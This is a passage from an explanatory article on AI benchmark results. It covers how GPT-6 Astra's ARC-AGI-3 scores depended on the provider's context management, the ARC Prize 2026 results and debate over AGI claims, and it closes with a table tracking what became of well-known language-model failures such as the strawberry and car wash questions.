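| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider's context management | 99.9% |

Under the standard conditions, a model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. With the provider's context management, the software also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets long. The last two rows show the same model on the same date under these different conditions, so the difference between them is not an improvement in the model.

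In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions. With these two settings switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels. The official score had badly understated what the model could do.

There are reasonable arguments for both sets of conditions. The standard conditions treat every company's model alike, and ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to succeed under them. But they make a model lose its reasoning after each move, while the people who played the games could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. The choice of conditions made more difference than the amount of reasoning. With the provider's context management, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even at its lowest reasoning setting, well above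 its best score under the standard conditions.

Before the launch, ARC Prize, which specializes in finding tasks that machines can't do, predicted that models would keep needing more moves than people, even in games the models could win. Less than six months after that prediction, GPT-6 Astra, running with the provider's context management, needed fewer moves than the typical successful player on 96% of levels.

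*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in results released on 4 December, again only with a special test setup. The winning entry in the ARC-AGI-2 contest scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Teams submitted these contest systems specifically for this benchmark, so their scores are not evidence about general-purpose models.

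These results don't show that models have met Chollet's criterion. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that GPT-6 Astra is a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. ARC Prize is already working on what the next benchmark should test. At the launch, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model that brought general intelligence. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports both his suggestion and researchers' objection that the 99.9% result depended on the provider's own setup.

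The scores are also weak evidence of how models handle trick questions. An unfamiliar game has no obvious answer to mislead the player, and the result of each move shows whether an idea was wrong. A model could be excellent at these games and still tell someone to walk to the car wash, because that question has an answer that seems obvious but is wrong, and the model gets no feedback.

### What became of the best-known failures

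The outcomes in this table are judgements, and they are best supported where someone tested later models on new questions. Where later models were tested only on the original question, the table gives the narrowest outcome that fits the evidence. The table includes ARC-AGI-3 for comparison.

| Failure | When models failed | Later result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 2016 | Above 90% in 2019, but significantly lower after researchers corrected for leftover clues | New questions still worked |
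| Marcus's prompts for GPT-2 | January 2020 | Five to seven of nine right in 2022, but the dead cow fooled the newer model | New questions still worked |
| GPT-3's nonsense questions | 2020 and 2022 | Later models reportedly passed the published examples, but models in 2026 still accept impossible requests | New questions still work |
| Memo Trap | 2022 | GPT-4 did worse than guessing in 2023 | Not fixed at that point |
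| Modus Tollens | 2022 | GPT-4 was almost perfect in 2023, on questions whose answer was always "yes" | Exact questions fixed |
| Alice's brother | 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost perfect on the original and poor on an unpublished variant | Exact question fixed |
| The r's in "strawberry" | 2024 | GPT-5.5 was right in April 2026 but wrong on "cranberry", in informal tries | Exact question fixed |
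| SimpleBench | 2024 | Best reported score of about 87% in 2026, close to the small human baseline | Closest to whole kind fixed |
| Car wash | February 2026 | Some models pass reliably, but others still fail it and similar questions in CORE-100 | New questions still work |
| ARC-AGI-3 (no trap) | March 2026 | 62.7% in September 2026, or 99.9% with the provider's context management | Whole kind fixed, but only with the provider's setup |
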